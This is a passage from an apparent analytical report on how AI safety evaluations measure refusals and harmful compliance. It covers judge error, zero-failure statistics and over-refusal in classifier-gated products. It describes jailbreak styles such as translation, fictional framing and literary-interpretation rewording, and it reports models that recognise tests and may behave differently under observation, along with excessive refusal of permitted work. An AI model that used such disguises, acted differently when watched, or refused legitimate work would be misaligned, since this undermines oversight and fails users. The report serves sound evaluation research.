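| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 92.0 |
| Balanced | 92% | 92% | 92.0 |
| Permissive | 60% | 99% | 73.0 |

The cautious and balanced models tie on the combined score, but the balanced one carries out four times as many harmful requests (8% against 2%), while the cautious one refuses two and a half times as many harmless ones. A hospital choosing an assistant for its staff and a company running a public chatbot might reasonably disagree about which model is better, so they need to see the two rates separately.

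Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. This limit makes it easier to mark a refusal as right or wrong. It also excludes much of the work that real attackers got Claude to help with, such as web development and translation, because that work has many legitimate uses.

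For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. The setup for open models matches what a motivated attacker would face, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. An open model could therefore score low because it lacks outside protection rather than because its safety training was poor.

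The first version doesn't measure persistence much beyond those common techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks and harms that are less clear-cut later. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks behind the index, and the index's other supporters include companies that build models or sell AI security. Their involvement may help the index become a standard, though some will have an interest in how their own products score.

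### The cost of over-refusal

Developers measure over-refusal per request when they test a model, but the classifiers around the model can also block users' requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at Fable 5's launch in June that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, so harmless users usually got a weaker answer instead of none.

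A trigger rate counts both malicious and harmless sessions, so it isn't an over-refusal rate. Most triggers could still be mistakes, though, because malicious users are probably rare. As a made-up example, suppose the safeguards trigger in 40 of every 1,000 sessions and one session in 1,000 is malicious. Even if they catch that one, the other 39 triggers interrupt harmless work. A session may also contain dozens of requests, so the share of requests blocked could be far below the share of sessions interrupted.

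Biologists bore much of the burden of false positives. Anthropic expected many in biology and accepted them because misuse there could be catastrophic. Accepting them let it release Fable to people in other fields. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

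If the classifiers had been blocking 100 biology requests a day, they would now block about 15. Users would be interrupted less often, but the drop is weak evidence about safety, because the 85 requests that now get through could all be harmless or could include a few dangerous ones. Judging the change also requires knowing what share of malicious biology requests the classifiers caught before and after it.

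A policy change can alter both error rates even when the model stays the same. Opus 5 launched with the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic now allowed everyone to search for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Refusing to check source code was therefore correct under the old rule but an over-refusal under the new one. Any comparison of the two models' launch figures would have to account for this change.

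### Measures of a long attack

The table shows what each measure counts and whether it could reveal residual compliance when an attacker keeps trying. The results are for the models named, which are not always the newest. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still has sections on harmlessness and agent safety, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Measure | What counts as a failure | Denominator | Result | Could it reveal compliance in a long attack? |
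|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests (Anthropic) | A harmful response | Harmful requests | Mythos Preview: 2.16% failed | No, since it doesn't measure persistence |
| Benign requests (Anthropic) | A refusal | Benign requests | Opus 4.5: 0.23% failed | No, it measures a cost |
| Safe completion (OpenAI) | Unsafe words or actions | Difficult test prompts | GPT-6 Sol: 2.0% failed on severe biological and chemical threats | Only if the prompts include one |
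| Fixed jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Failure to refuse | Jailbreak requests | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% failed on cybersecurity | Only weakness to attacks already written |
| Multi-turn tests (Anthropic) | An undesirable response during a conversation | Test conversations or responses | Mythos 5.1: about level with Mythos 5 | Partly, within one conversation |
| Multi-turn tests by budget (OpenAI) | Unsafe help in any of n attempts | Sets of n attempts | GPT-6 Sol: better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget | Yes, up to the largest budget tested |
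| Malicious coding requests (Anthropic) | Failure to refuse | Malicious requests | Opus 4.5: 0 of 150 failed | Little, unless the attacker adapts |
| Search for a universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across many requests | Hours of testing | Fable 5.1: no critical-severity jailbreak found | Yes, but it misses narrower successes |
| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Helping with harm or refusing harmless requests | Requests of each kind | 56 models at launch | Little, since it uses common techniques |
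| Safeguard triggers (Anthropic) | None, as it counts all triggers | User sessions | Fable 5: under 5% of sessions | No, missed attacks leave no trigger |

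## How far can the figures be trusted?

Each of these rates depends on a person, or more often another AI model, judging whether a response was harmful. It also depends on which requests the testers sent, how many times, and to which version of the product. Some mistakes in these choices make a model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, but they don't simply cancel out.

### Four ways to judge the same test

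In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues published the test mentioned near the beginning, in which Llama 2-7B answered each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. A request counted as a success if at least one answer to it was judged successful. The result depended heavily on the evaluator.

| Evaluator | What counts as a success | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | An answer with none of the refusal phrases on a list | 100% |
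| Trained classifier | An answer with a risk score above 0.5 | 80% |
| Judge model with a scoring guide | An answer that doesn't refuse and is specific and convincing enough to score above 0.5 | 50% |
| Manual reading | An answer that the reader considered successful | About 42% |

Keyword matching usually overstates residual compliance because it counts rambling answers as compliance if they contain no refusal phrase. Some of the answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, and each of the 100 tries was another chance to produce one. The method can also miss harmful answers that include a refusal phrase. When the researchers used persuasion against Vicuna, another small model, the judge model counted all 50 requests as successes, while keyword matching counted only 46.

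The classifier was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its errors have no consistent direction. Across three models, it counted 94 of 150 translated requests as successes, while the judge model counted four. For an attack that wraps requests in science fiction, the classifier counted none and the judge model counted 56. Translation therefore ranked first of the eight attacks by the classifier's counts and last by the judge model's.

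The judge model came closest to the manual reading, differing by about four requests out of 50. Its scoring guide calls for the higher score when in doubt, which may explain part of the difference. But the manual reading was informal and had no written criteria, so its figure of 42% isn't a true value for checking the others.

A judge's errors affect low and high rates differently. Nguyen and colleagues give the relation

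reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If a model gives harmful answers 50% of the time, the measured rate will be 46%, slightly too low. If it gives them 1% of the time, the measured rate will be about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the answers flagged as harmful will be false alarms. A judge that is adequate for testing a model that often gives harmful answers can therefore be misleading when used on one that rarely does.

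Repeated attempts increase the effect of judging errors. With a false alarm rate of 1% and 50 independent tries per request, 39.5% of requests would count as successes even if the model never gave harmful help. Some of the apparent effect of persistence may therefore come from judging more answers. Testers can reduce this error by having people read every apparent success, which is practical when there are few, or by requiring several judges to agree, as Franco did with a panel of five.

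### Frequent refusals, frequent harm

A refusal rate can't replace a measure of harm. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o-mini played a client who tried, over up to ten turns, to draw the counsellor into harmful behaviour such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. It also judged each conversation and could revise a failed attack up to five times.

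The clients weren't criminals, so these results don't measure compliance with malicious requests. But they show how far refusal and harm can separate.

| Model | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.557 | 0.922 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.970 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.030 | 0.914 |

Of the eight models, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused most often, over 20 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet attacks on the two succeeded equally often. MiniMax M2.5 refused least often but had the lowest attack success rate.

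Both of Haiku's rates can be true because the judge scored refusal and harm separately. A response counted as a refusal if it declined, set a boundary or steered the conversation back towards therapy. An attack counted as a success if the conversation scored at least 2 out of 5 for harm. A counsellor can refuse to agree that a client is worthless and then suggest that she is exaggerating her problems. If both rates describe the same set of conversations, at least

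0.859 + 0.970 − 1 = 82.9%

of them contained a refusal and still counted as harmful. The revisions widened the gap. They raised attack success against Haiku from 0.789 to 0.970, while its refusal rate barely changed.

The 0.970 figure is probably too high. The judge's instructions describe a score of 2 as "Minimal Concern", but Lee and colleagues count it as clinically significant harm. Many people would consider one of their examples at this level ordinary counselling. A client says that colleagues are deliberately excluding her from meetings, and the counsellor calls this painful and gently asks whether there could be another explanation.

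The checks on the judge are also weaker than they first appear. Two experts agreed with it on 86.8% and 80.0% of the samples they rated. But most samples were harmful, so a judge that said "harmful" nearly every time would also have agreed with them often. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.33 for one expert and 0.39 for the other, which is only fair agreement. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rejudged 552 of Haiku's replies and agreed with the original verdict on 49.6% of them. Lee and colleagues attribute such disagreement to differences in how the counsellor models behaved, but this doesn't explain why two judges would reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

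### No failures in 300 trials

Even a perfect judge can't find failures that don't occur during the test. Suppose a model refuses 300 malicious requests out of 300. If its true failure rate were 1%, and the trials were independent, the chance of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The same rule applies to hours spent looking for a universal jailbreak.

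| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Expected failures in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 0.3% | 41% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1 |

Random sampling doesn't bias the measured failure rate on average. But when failures are rare, most tests of this size will find none, and anyone who takes that to mean the model never fails will overestimate its safety. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass about three in four of these tests, yet an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would get around ten harmful answers.

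How precisely the compliance rate must be known depends on the harm. A developer might tolerate one scam email per 1,000 malicious requests, but not one workable plan for a biological weapon. To show with 95% confidence that the compliance rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would flag about 300 of them in a test that size, and experts would have to read them all.

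Trials are also rarely independent. Testers often send the same request several times, and a model that refuses it once is likely to refuse it again. A standard correction is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m the number of tries per request, and ρ the correlation between tries at the same request. If the 300 trials were 30 requests sent ten times each, and ρ was 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 55 independent trials. The highest plausible failure rate would then be about 5% instead of 1%. Reports that ignore this make a clean result look stronger than it is.

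### Blunt requests and missing classifiers

A large test can still be unrepresentative. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote bluntly worded harmful requests from an MLCommons collection as exercises in interpreting literary, theological or bureaucratic texts. They sent both versions to 31 models from 11 developers, in single messages. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, ranging from 37% to 65% across the five rewriting styles.

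A developer that tested its model only on the original, bluntly worded requests would have good reason to call it safe, but would overestimate how well it recognises the same aim in unfamiliar language. Even Anthropic's models, which did best, failed on 16.7% of the rewritten requests, 14 percentage points more than on the originals.

The 55% has its own upward bias. Three judge models decided by majority whether each response was unsafe, but they didn't score how useful it was. The rewritten requests asked for an interpretation of a passage, so some responses may have explained it without giving much practical help. DeepSeek V3.2 both rewrote the requests and served as one of the judges. Disguises also vary in how hard they are to resist, since the fixed ones in Franco's study almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8.

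Turning off a product's safeguard classifiers has the opposite effect, making the product look less safe than it is. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, are an extreme case. The early variant without biology classifiers refused 2.1% of requests about evading biosecurity screening, while all three configurations with production safeguards refused 100%.

Yet tests of the production versions alone would have missed the problem. SecureBio warns that attackers might get past the classifiers, and that developers may switch them off for trusted users. For those users, the result for the model alone is the relevant one. The two measurements fit together as

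system failure rate = model failure rate × share of the model's failures that the classifiers miss

Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of the model's failures. The whole system then fails on about 1% of requests if the model alone fails on 98%, and on 0.01% if the model alone fails on 1%. It would be hard to tell these two systems apart with a benchmark of a few hundred requests, even though the first fails about 100 times as often.

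The classifiers' miss rate has to be measured on requests where the model itself failed. A disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past a classifier, so multiplying two rates from separate tests would probably make the system look too safe.

### How useful is a harmful answer?

A yes-or-no score gives a vague, mistaken answer the same weight as a precise, correct one. A judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer is will do better, but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, an answer can be both and still be wrong. Counting such answers overstates the danger.

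The same scoring can also hide a growing danger as models become more capable. A simple estimate of the useful help an attacker gets is

useful answers = requests × compliance rate × share of answers that are correct

A new model can comply with fewer malicious requests than its predecessor and still give more correct harmful answers. Suppose the older model complies with 4% of malicious requests and gets 20% of those answers right, while the newer one complies with 2% and gets 60% right. In 1,000 malicious requests, the older model gives eight correct harmful answers and the newer one gives twelve.

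The gain in accuracy in this example is plausible. On a set of difficult virology questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excludes refused questions from this score, so the score measures the quality of the answers the model gives, not how much help a customer could get. Developers need both measures, but few publish them together for the same requests.

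Some responses are hard to score, even for an expert. In some of the screening tests, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped with the rest. SecureBio notes that this can reduce the direct risk, but that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous version. Scoring such a response as either safe or fully compliant would therefore misstate the risk.

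### Models that recognise tests

The figures apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way with real users as it does in tests. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

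OpenAI reports in its GPT-6.2 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it, and argues that people should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length.

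If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, published scores will understate its residual compliance. The reported rate is a mixture:

reported rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises. In the worst case it never complies when aware, so its rate with real users would be the reported rate divided by (1 − a). If a were 41.1%, a reported 2% would mean 3.4% in real use. If a were 90%, it would mean 20%. These are only illustrations, because a set of blunt malicious requests might arouse more or less suspicion than Apollo's samples did.

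Recognising a test doesn't have to change a model's response, though. The reason to refuse to write ransomware is the same whether or not the model thinks it is being graded. The GPT-6.2 results also suggest that recognising a test doesn't have a very strong effect. In OpenAI's own tests, the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and SecureBio found a variant that hardly ever refused. If recognising a test reliably made GPT-6.2 Astra refuse, neither problem should have appeared in testing.

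A model that suspects a test might also comply more often than it would in real use, because it reasons that nobody will get hurt. Signs that a model suspects a test don't show whether this made it more or less compliant, so testers would have to send matching requests in settings that look more and less like a test and compare the refusal rates. Covert tests such as GAO's also help, because a session with an ordinary subscriber account gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is less reliable, since a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

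When OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, it said that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, doesn't establish reliability across settings. It added that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The same caution applies to a refusal test that finds no failures.

### What makes two figures comparable

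Suppose two invented reports each give an attack success rate of 4%.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Requests with at least one success | Individual attempts |
| Attempts per request | 1 | 25 |
| Success means | Specific, usable help | Any answer without a refusal phrase |
| Wording of requests | Blunt | Disguised |
| Classifiers | On | Off |
| Human check of the judge | 200 answers | None |

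The difference in counting method alone makes these figures incomparable. Report B's 4% success rate per attempt could be anything from 4% to 100% per request, depending on how the successes are spread, and readers can't calculate the per-request rate unless the report gives results for each request. B's looser definition of success, disguised requests and lack of classifiers probably all raise its figure, but the reports don't show by how much.

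A report has to state what counts as a success, whether the success rate is per attempt or per request, and how many attempts the attacker had. It also has to identify the requests and how the testers chose them, the exact version of the model tested, its system prompt and randomness settings, and which safeguards were on. It has to name the model that judged the answers and give that judge's instructions, threshold for success and error rates against human labels on similar answers. Finally, it has to say whether the same judge guided the attack, because an attacker that optimises against a judge may learn to exploit its mistakes.

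The number of attempts doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that used a fictional scenario and one that repeatedly reworded the request. Rewording succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional scenario 32% when rewording could run five separate searches and the fictional scenario had one try. When both had at most five answers per request and rewording could run only one search, the fictional scenario succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. The second comparison gave rewording fewer starting points as well as fewer tries, so a report also needs to describe how the attacker could use its attempts and when it stopped.

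Nguyen and colleagues also recommend a matched baseline. If an attack gets five answers per request, testers should send the unaltered request five times too, with the same settings. This separates the effect of the attack from the effect of asking repeatedly. Testers should also repeat the whole experiment and report how much the results vary. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat theirs, so they don't claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.
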